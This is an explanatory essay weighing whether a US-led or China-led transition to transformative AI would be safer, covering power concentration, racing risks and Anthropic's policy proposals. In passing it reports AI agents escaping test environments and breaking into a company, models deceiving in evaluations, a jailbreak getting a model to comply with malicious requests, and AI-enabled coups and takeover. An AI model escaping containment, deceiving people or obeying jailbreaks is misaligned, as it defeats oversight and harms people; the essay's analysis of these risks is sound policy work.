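# Dangers of a United States–led transition to transformative AI

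## What the comparison between American and Chinese leadership claims

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify what kind of system would do this. In a US-led transition, American companies or the American government hold the most capable AI while it becomes transformative. In a China-led transition, Chinese companies or the Chinese state hold it. Many people who work on American AI policy believe that a US-led transition would go far better, though they more often assume this than argue for it.

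The stakes look so high because some people expect the leader to win permanently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate every rival. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains, whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A country may also be able to destroy its rivals but not rule them, which would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

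The usual route to such a lead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very fast because AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, and developers can run many copies at once. A country that enters this loop a few months early could come out years ahead. If it used that lead to dominate, the result might be lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for a very long time with no practical way to change them.

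### Where the two countries stand

American companies lead at the end of 2026, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in November 2026, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay from the Hoover Institution. The best American and Chinese models are nearly level in test scores, with a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's annual AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). These figures do not conflict, because a lag of several months can amount to a few percent on a test. Samm Sacks,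 a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview with Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

The American lead is much wider in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimated the national ratio at about nine to one. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research splits imperfectly into parallel tasks. China could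 cancel much of that advantage by training on American models' outputs to copy them, or by stealing the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. China also builds faster. Wang counted nearly 2,000 gigawatts of new Chinese electrical capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States.

The countries also differ in who would control the technology. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal described the Chinese Communist Party as firmly in command of China's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from its own. In the United States, private firms build the most capable systems, and Segal found no settled balance of power between them and the government. "American leadership" could therefore mean leadership by the government or by these firms.

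### The step that the symmetry objection attacks

The argument for racing China to powerful AI has several premises that its advocates tend to run together. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* (2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, separated four:

1. AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
2. It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to be the first country to gain that advantage. Mateusz calls this the "beneficial US hegemony thesis".
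3. The United States can build such AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is America's best bet even if rivals respond by racing too.

The full argument became prominent in 2024 through essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. A commission that advises the US Congress on China then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

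Most critics dispute the fourth premise, replying that China was not seeking world domination through AI and that an American sprint might provoke it to start. Mateusz thinks the third premise deserves more doubt than it has received, since even a large lead might not let America impose its will, as it failed to do against far weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale observed that much thinking on AI policy assumes that domination through AI is possible, and set out to examine the concrete pathways one at a time.

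The symmetry objection to the second premise is that American leadership in AI also risks catastrophe, so its advantage over Chinese leadership is smaller than people assume. The main worry is power concentration, in which a small group, such as a few companies or a president's circle, gains control over decisions that many people and institutions now share. The group might do this through an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. The plotters could use AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to them, or they could have exclusive access to the best systems. Power could also concentrate more slowly through democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties. People who raise the objection also point to mass surveillance and the coercion of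 other countries. Some add gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover.

Tomás B. raised the objection in April 2025 in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asking whether anyone had written a justification for the assumption. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) He was a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. His question bears directly on the second premise, because "good" there has to mean good for somebody. Mateusz noted that advocates usually don't say whom they mean and, when pressed, answer with American or democratic values, or with humanity in general. Anthropic, for instance, argues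 in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead.

The objection can matter even if it doesn't show that America would be as bad as China. The second premise is only that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance. Racing has drawbacks, so the fourth premise depends on how much better it would be.

### How large a gap racing requires

The main drawback of racing for the lead is a greater chance of catastrophe. Developers in a hurry neglect safety and may lose control of what they build, and a country that expects to lose the race may strike first. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Parrack described the resulting choice as one between risking loss of control of AI and risking loss of the lead.

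Some invented numbers show how the two trade off. Let a catastrophe, such as human extinction, have a value of 0 and an ideal outcome a value of 1. Let a US-led outcome be worth u = 0.8 and a China-led one c = 0.3. The gap is the difference in expected value between the two, here 0.5. Suppose that America has a 70% chance of leading if it does not race and a 90% chance if it does. Leaving catastrophe aside for a moment:

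- without racing, expected value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65
- with racing, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

If racing adds a risk r of catastrophe, racing is still the better choice as long as (1 − r) × 0.75 exceeds 0.65, which means r must be below about 13%.

This assumes that an American lead remains in the hands of accountable institutions. Let k be the chance that a small group captures it, and suppose for now that a captured America is exactly as bad as a China-led outcome. A US-led transition is then worth (1 − k)u + kc. Subtracting c gives the new gap:

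(1 − k)(u − c)

A 30% chance of capture reduces the gap by 30%. The tolerable added risk falls proportionally less, from 13% to about 11%, and is still about 8% at k = 0.6, because capture also lowers the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

| Assumption | US-led value | China-led value | Gap | Tolerable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capture | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 13.3% |
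| 30% chance of capture | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 11.4% |
| 60% chance of capture | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 8.3% |
| 60% chance of capture, captured America worth only 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 4.3% |
| No capture, China-led outcome worth 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.8% |

On every row, someone who thinks racing adds 2% to the risk of catastrophe will favour it, and someone who thinks it adds 15% will reject it. The symmetry objection changes the decision only for people whose estimates fall in between, which is probably a lot of people, since nobody knows the added risk precisely.

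The tolerable risk depends on how much racing raises the chance of an American lead, as well as on the gap. If racing raises that chance from 85% to 90%, instead of from 70% to 90%, the tolerable risk falls to about 3%, even with no capture at all. Parrack argues for slowing down on these grounds, saying that the real American advantage is computing power, which slower research would mostly leave intact, so racing helps less than it seems to. Someone can accept this argument and still believe that a China-led transition would be terrible.

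### Dangers that both countries share

A danger can make a US-led transition worse without making it any less preferable to a China-led one. The level is how good or bad an outcome is in itself, and the gap is the difference between two levels. If a harm lowers the value of both outcomes by 0.1, the US-led one falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the China-led one from 0.3 to 0.2, so the gap stays at 0.5. The tolerable risk from racing rises to about 15%, because both futures are now worth less.

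Shared risks of total ruin have a slightly different effect. If either country's lead had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe whatever the other did, the values would be 0.6 and 0.225. The gap would shrink to 0.375, but the tolerable added risk would remain at 13.3%, because it depends on the ratio between the two values and a shared risk of ruin reduces both by the same proportion. Either way, a list of things that could go wrong in America is not an argument against preferring American leadership unless it is compared with how much of the list would also go wrong under Chinese leadership.

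What does close the gap is a difference between the countries turning out smaller than people assumed, and that can happen in three ways.

If the American lead is likely to be captured, k is high. As long as a captured America is no worse than a China-led outcome, a high k can bring (1 − k)(u − c) close to zero but never below it. Someone who believes only that capture is likely should therefore still prefer American leadership, even if only slightly.

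A captured America may also be worse than assumed, partly because a faction that controlled nine times China's AI capacity would face weaker opposition from abroad than a Chinese leadership would. If a captured America is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, American and Chinese leadership score equally when the chance of capture is about 71%, and Chinese leadership scores higher above that.

A China-led transition may also turn out better than assumed, which would mean a higher c. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that some common objections to Party rule, such as its persecution of minorities, are less decisive over the very long term than they appear. The argument is fairly utilitarian, and the essay concedes that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights apart from their effects on welfare. Doubts about whether a lead would bring decisive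 strategic advantage could also raise c, because a China-led transition would not mean a world under Party rule if the United States and its allies could still govern themselves. In the table, raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 weakens the case for racing slightly more than a 60% chance of capture does.

### A worked attempt with real guesses

One published simulation, written as a dialogue between two invented characters, puts numbers that its author was prepared to defend on the same comparison. Abdullah, who is at first sceptical about racing, gives extinction a value of 0 and AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure a value of 1. He then draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results. Assuming no catastrophe, his mean values are 0.95 if America wins a race and 0.8 if China does. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if America wins and 20%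 if China does. If America instead drops out of the race, he assumes that China takes more care, which lowers the risk to 15% and raises the value to 0.85.

Racing wins narrowly, by 0.754 to 0.722, and Abdullah changes his mind.

His gap is far smaller than 0.5. After allowing for catastrophe, he values an American win at about 0.86 and a Chinese one at 0.64. About two fifths of the difference comes from his guess that China would be less careful about safety, which has little to do with democracy. His estimates also already account for capture. He gives a 35% chance that the people in control of American AI would ignore the public and take all power for themselves, and he lists this among his reasons for not rating a Chinese future much lower than an American one.

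The result is narrow in good part because of a flaw that Abdullah admits but expects to matter only slightly. He draws each country's arrival date separately from a range spanning decades, so the one-year head start he gives America has little effect. His averages imply that America wins only about 53% of the races. If it won 90%, racing would score about 0.83, and its margin over withdrawing would more than triple.

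Abdullah also tests a third option, in which America campaigns for the international consortium and China builds the AI alone if the campaign fails. If the campaign has a 10% chance of success, this option scores 0.748, slightly less than racing. At 20%, it scores 0.774, more than racing. On his numbers, the two options score equally when the chance of success is roughly one in eight. Benjamin, the other character, finds 10% believable and 20% too high.

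## The case that an American lead is much safer

Abdullah's numbers put an American win only moderately ahead of a Chinese one. People who think an American lead is much safer see a far wider gap, mostly because they expect AI to make dictatorship harder to escape. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for the competition with China, is the fullest recent statement of this view from a frontier AI company.

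### From human enforcers to a long lead

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have been limited in the past by their dependence on other people to carry out repression, and that powerful AI may end this dependence. No ruler can watch and punish a whole population alone. He needs police, censors and soldiers, who may refuse an order, take a bribe or change sides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that human beings often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy with powerful AI would not face those limits.

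Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state has persecuted Uyghurs and other minorities. Security agencies there combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications, which allowed repression on a scale that officers could not have managed alone. China has also exported such technology to other autocratic governments. This is good evidence that AI lets enforcers do much more, but weaker evidence that a state could rule without them, which is what would make a dictatorship permanent.

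Anthropic then argues that the political system in which companies build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use, and therefore whose interests it serves. Part of the reason is that whoever builds a model decides who can use it first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects countries that adopt American AI to join America in setting norms, which would make the coalition more attractive to others.

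Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and cracked down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. When rivals are only a few months behind, companies rush out products and governments put off regulation. Amodei describes a long lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. A six-month delay for safety work would use up nearly all of that lead, but would leave a year of an 18-month lead.

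In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, although China adopts AI faster and sells it more cheaply. America therefore leads in both scenarios, by a wide margin in one and a narrow margin in the other. A Chinese lead of 24 months would also give China time to be careful, so the reason for preferring an American lead has to be that Americans would use the time better.

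Anthropic offers evidence for this. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. A US government body also found that when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The difference is large, but it concerns misuse by customers more than loss of control. Chinese labs might also behave differently if they had a comfortable lead and were no longer struggling to catch up.

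Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would be most productive if America had a large advantage. China's response has so far been hostile. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry took this as proof that America was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the Foreign Ministry called his warnings "fearmongering".

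These public statements came shortly before a meeting between the two countries' leaders, so they may not show what Beijing would accept in private. But a government that thinks its rival is using safety to hold it back has a reason to refuse a deal, and chip restrictions make that suspicion more believable.

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner made a more drastic version of the case in 2024. He expected AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition had similar numbers but far better technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people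 and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He reasoned that if AI did decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

The analogy shows what superior equipment can do once an army has it. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a lead in AI begins as designs that a country still has to test and manufacture. Aschenbrenner answered that robot factories would multiply quickly. Even so, a country ahead in research but slow to build might not get the advantage he described, and China currently builds faster than the United States.

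He also worried that a dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt at home. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might never end.

### The argument from liberty

It matters which country leads because the leader might become dominant. Proponents favor America because its citizens can restrain their government. They can vote it out, challenge it in court, expose it in the press or leave the country. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Communist Party or challenge it in an independent court, and censors decide what newspapers may print.

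Aschenbrenner's evidence included the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the censorship of text messages. Chinese police have also called in families whose children attended protests abroad, so critics who emigrate are not wholly beyond the Party's reach. One contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum debate added the pandemic lockdowns, which confined tens of millions of people to their homes without due process. The one-child policy also alarmed this contributor, even if it had little effect on the population, because the state believed it had the right to decide how many children people could have. The contributor nevertheless thought China had been less warlike than the United States in recent decades, and favoured cooperation over reckless racing.

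Another version of the argument does not assume that American values are better. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in freedom and democracy because he did not know what the right values were. A society that allows dissent and competition can discover and correct its mistakes. If AI is about to bring lock-in, it would be better to lock in institutions that can still correct themselves.

The forum essay that found some objections to Party rule less decisive over the very long term reached a similar conclusion. Its Australian author expects most people in a Party-led future to live fairly well, but expects that future to miss most of the value further moral progress could bring. Much of the moral progress of recent centuries, such as greater concern for women, minorities and animals, came from arguments that an authoritarian government could have suppressed. The essay also cites Taiwan, which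 shares much of China's cultural heritage and has become a liberal democracy, as a sign that the problem is the Party's system of government and not Chinese culture.

This advantage lasts only as long as the institutions do. Another forum contributor, who grew up in Hong Kong, noted that even very reliable institutions fail eventually. If a democracy has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving 459 periods in a row is below 1%. Many failed democracies have recovered, but recovery usually requires soldiers, officials or workers to stop cooperating with the new rulers. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary in America as well as in China.

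### What the proponents concede

Amodei does not treat American power as safe in itself. In his January essay, he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, considering their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party came first, democracies with competitive AI second, other non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. The United States has at least as much access to AI and political power as China, so China's top ranking depends on its autocratic government and record of repression.

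He admitted it was awkward for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. They control large data centres, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. The main things they lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei also worries about democracies, because AI could replace human enforcers there too. American law has safeguards against using the army or the intelligence services against citizens, such as the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round these safeguards, and he thinks some are already eroding in some democracies. He would use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would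 therefore rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons only under strict oversight, because without it a handful of people could control a drone army. Anthropic and the Pentagon soon clashed over such limits.

By June, Amodei's proposals were more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggested giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning their domestic use. He wanted to stop the government from buying people's personal data for bulk analysis, and to give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI as capable as the government's. He worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

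Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and require its members to have safeguards similar to those he had listed. The United States did not meet that standard in June, because its government could still legally buy the data.

### America or democracies in general

Proponents usually write about "democracies", but in Anthropic's favourable scenario every leading lab is in the United States. How American officials and companies behave then matters more than how a typical democracy behaves.

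The claim about human enforcers applies to every state. In China, their reluctance to carry out orders is one of the few checks on the Party, so losing it could make Party rule permanent. America would also lose a check, but would keep its elections and courts if those still worked. Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: model capability, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It then sets political stability aside, although that is the front where the condition of American institutions matters most.

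The claim that the builder's political system shapes the rules fits China better than America. The Communist Party commands Chinese firms, whereas private companies decide much of how American models behave, and voters cannot remove their executives. Anthropic believes that elected governments should be responsible for the rules, but in the United States that is still largely an aim.

Elections also mainly protect the people who can vote in them, so Tomás B.'s question about non-citizens applies here too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a related objection to Amodei, who himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. According to this objection, authoritarianism concerns a country's internal affairs, so foreigners should ask which country is more aggressive abroad. Proponents can reply that China exports surveillance tools,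 and that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its system on everyone. Surveillance exports are a danger even without such an advantage, but a much smaller one than an imposed system.

Proponents also disagree about what America should do once it is far ahead. Aschenbrenner would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. Amodei wants democracies to contain autocracies and use intelligence services to weaken them from within. He also raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government. A Chinese official who took that possibility seriously would have more reason to fear an American lead, and perhaps to sabotage it.

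Whether America would use its lead for safety depends on its current companies and government. In January Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, but by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling for slower progress in AI capabilities and warning that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. American companies are one another's closest competitors, so a longer lead over China would not end that race. Amodei had suggested a common legal framework to restrain them. He is more cautious about a complete halt. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei would support a pause only if it included a verifiable freeze in China.

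### Who gains from the recommendations

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Action against distillation would protect its models from copying, chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would widen its market. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan cites, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Anthropic also had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

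Critics draw different conclusions from this. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, in which he warned about a gold rush he was helping to lead. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper with an obvious interest of its own, attributes the May paper to fear of Chinese progress in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

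A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong. Several of the forum writers, who had no comparable stake in chip controls, also preferred an American lead. Some of Anthropic's proposals, such as mandatory outside testing with a government power to block the release of dangerous models, would cost it money. The California and New York transparency laws that it supported exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which suggests that it was not trying to keep out small rivals.

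The motive gives more reason to doubt the particular policies than to doubt the preference for America. Someone could agree that a US-led transition would be better and still think that Anthropic overstates how much chip controls would achieve, or understates how much they would harm relations with China. The policies would also leave the most capable AI with a few companies of the kind Amodei lists as a danger. An independent trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, but it has no authority over Anthropic's competitors.

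## The case that the gap is small or unproven

People who doubt that an American lead is much safer tend to run four arguments together, sometimes in a single essay:

- The burden-of-proof argument: people who prefer American control owe a justification and haven't given one.
- The mirror argument: every charge against China has an American counterpart.
- The control argument: a party obsessed with keeping power may be quicker to stop a dangerous AI system.
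- The regime argument: whoever holds office at the decisive moment will rule, whatever the constitution says.

If the burden-of-proof argument is correct, the size of the gap is unknown. The mirror and regime arguments imply that the gap is small, and the control argument implies that it could be reversed.

### Who owes a justification

Tomás B. made the burden-of-proof argument in 2025. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, but complained that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's Sam Altman took American superiority as given. He added that if the intelligence of the governing class mattered, China's seemed well ahead.

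His suspicion is reasonable, partly because companies that gain from a race have promoted the idea of one. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In a reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald argued that censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, as when China suppressed information about the origins of COVID. He also thought that American courts, voters and journalists would have some chance of stopping a person who tried to seize power with early AI. But he doubted that anyone faces a choice between American AI and Chinese AI. He thought a more realistic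 choice was between Chinese AI that arrives 6 to 12 months after American AI and Chinese AI that arrives 3 to 6 months after it.

Jackson Wagner thought that people started discussing the morals of national leaders too soon, and that they should first ask whether a country's labs could build AI that obeys anyone. He looked for Chinese counterparts to the American and British government safety institutes, the labs' published safety plans and the employees who had resigned in protest, and saw almost none. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a 2024 report by the safety organisation Concordia AI, which described a Chinese debate that sometimes extended to human extinction, though it was much less prominent than the American one.

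Evidence about what each population values is weaker. One reader of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* worried that belief in eternal punishment, which would be alarming in anyone who might control the far future, is more common in the West. A researcher replied with survey results in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, and the Chinese answers may have been noisier. The better replies to Tomás B. are therefore about institutions.

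The burden-of-proof argument can no longer rest on the claim that nobody has offered a justification, because people now have. It also never showed that the gap was small, since a government has to act on its best estimate even when nobody can prove it right. But it is still reasonable to ask for a precise justification. A participant in another forum discussion had heard the same person say in one setting that a Chinese win would raise the risk of AI takeover, and in another that the real problem was Chinese values. These reasons support different policies, since shared safety standards could help if the problem is carelessness but would do nothing about Party rule. Another participant attributed about two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to takeover risk and three fifths to a worse future if humans stayed in control.

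### Matching the charges

In June 2026, a forum writer from a country allied with the United States made the fullest version of the argument that American conduct mirrors China's. Anthropic had charged that China uses AI for repression, and he compared this with what the United States was doing. He said the White House was using AI to help fight illegal wars and hack foreign governments and companies, and had tried to harm an American company that raised safety concerns. He concluded that China would probably not win the race, but that it wouldn't be much worse if it did.

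He was most convincing when he checked the specific claim that censorship will turn Chinese models into skilled liars, because developers reward them for false accounts of sensitive subjects. He found no good evidence for it. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%, while two OpenAI models scored about 47% and 59%. In an older test, a game with hidden roles, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, and the Chinese models were worse at deceiving than their American rivals. These were narrow tests, and the only American models in the first were OpenAI's two. Researchers who audited DeepSeek also found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, which is at least close to deception.

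The broader comparison relies on matching examples, which show that both governments do a certain kind of thing, but not that they do it equally often or to equally many people. Sanctions on a few officials and the detention of about a million people each count as one example. In an earlier draft, the writer tried to project both countries' behaviour forward. He covered the persecution of the Uyghurs, and imagined America using AI to impose financial sanctions automatically on critics, as it had already done by hand to officials of the International Criminal Court. He dropped this part because he couldn't tell a reasonable extrapolation from an unreasonable one, but the argument depends on that extrapolation.

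Choosing a single number doesn't solve this. In a related discussion, one commenter proposed judging how governments treat their own people by their imprisonment rates, which favours China because the American rate is about five times higher. Others replied that this measure leaves out censorship, the one-child policy and the household registration system, which limits where rural Chinese people can settle. The commenter later agreed that it was a weaker signal than he had thought. It is also the wrong measure here, because suppression of opposition is what could make an AI-backed regime permanent, and most American prisoners are not in prison for opposing the government.

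The mirror argument is stronger on conduct abroad than at home, because the United States has been much more violent abroad than China in recent decades. American institutions also have serious faults at home, which make a US-led transition less valuable, but still more valuable than a China-led one.

### Which threat from China

People who fear a Chinese lead may have different outcomes in mind. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguished three: China might overthrow Western governments, become so rich and prestigious that other countries copied its system, or secure its own regime against being overthrown by America.

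Panickssery considered the fear of Chinese conquest unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. He also cited Henry Kissinger's view that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, while China does not try to convert others.

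Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Panickssery wrote that China had never attacked a country it didn't border, but a commenter pointed to its invasion of a kingdom in Sri Lanka. Another commenter noted that a country could conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour after another. His essay also left out Taiwan, though he later argued that Beijing's claim to the island was a special case, not a sign of wider ambitions.

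Panickssery himself raised the most damaging objection. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a country with almost no army that had barely left its own continent, and would soon have been wrong. Restraint by a country that couldn't project power across an ocean is poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage. One of his readers thought China would obviously take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence.

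Panickssery's case is stronger if AI brings only an ordinary military or economic advantage, because Chinese Communist Party rule would then stay mostly inside China. The Chinese people would still live under a stronger dictatorship. An American lead would prevent this only if the United States used its advantage to change China's government, a policy he calls bellicose.

### Shih's argument about the brakes

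The control argument comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders. Shih was struck by a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Party's top committee, said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih attributed this caution to the Party's fear that someone, abroad or in its own ranks, would use AI to usurp its power.

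He expected the Party to place people in every government agency and company that used advanced AI, with orders to stop it if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek's headquarters already had such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company did. The forum writer who made the mirror argument concluded that the more cynically someone views the Party's attachment to power, the more they should trust it to stop AI from escaping control.

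Official documents support part of this. Since September 2024, Chinese regulators have described a future in which AI copies itself and competes with humans for control. In May 2026 they told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Trump, by contrast, promised the United Nations in September 2026 that he would encourage AI and not rein it in, as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

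Written plans are only weak evidence that China would stop a valuable project. When Patel asked what would make the Party's people shut down an AI project, Shih's example was AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. A system that never mentioned Falun Gong but quietly deceived its developers might not alarm a political minder. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Enforcement is also unreliable. Chinese regulators act in bursts that follow political orders and remain "selective and uneven", according to a report cited in *Local detours on a narrow path*.

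Chinese companies have not acted as if they were being held back. Thorbecke reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, suggested Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the risks that worried Americans. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning in November about a threat to human survival without calling for a slowdown. That same month, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", so the two governments' public positions may be closer than the September speech suggests.

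The forum writer's best example of restraint was China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban, even though Chinese labs were short of computing power. But Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry, so the refusal may have had little to do with fear of AI.

Even a government that wants to slow AI development when it becomes dangerous has to learn that something is wrong. Officials in authoritarian systems have strong reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. Chinese authorities have punished people who publicized real problems, so a worried engineer there would have to report privately to superiors and hope that they listened. In the United States, an employee can go to the press. An Anthropic researcher recently resigned and warned that people building the technology believe it could kill everyone. Public warnings don't force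 anyone to act, and the American government might respond too late, but they give outsiders a chance to demand action.

The Chinese Communist Party's desire for control is still a reason to doubt that China would be more reckless with AI, but it doesn't establish that China would be safer. Firm Party control would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also make the Party more likely to succeed in using AI to rule forever.

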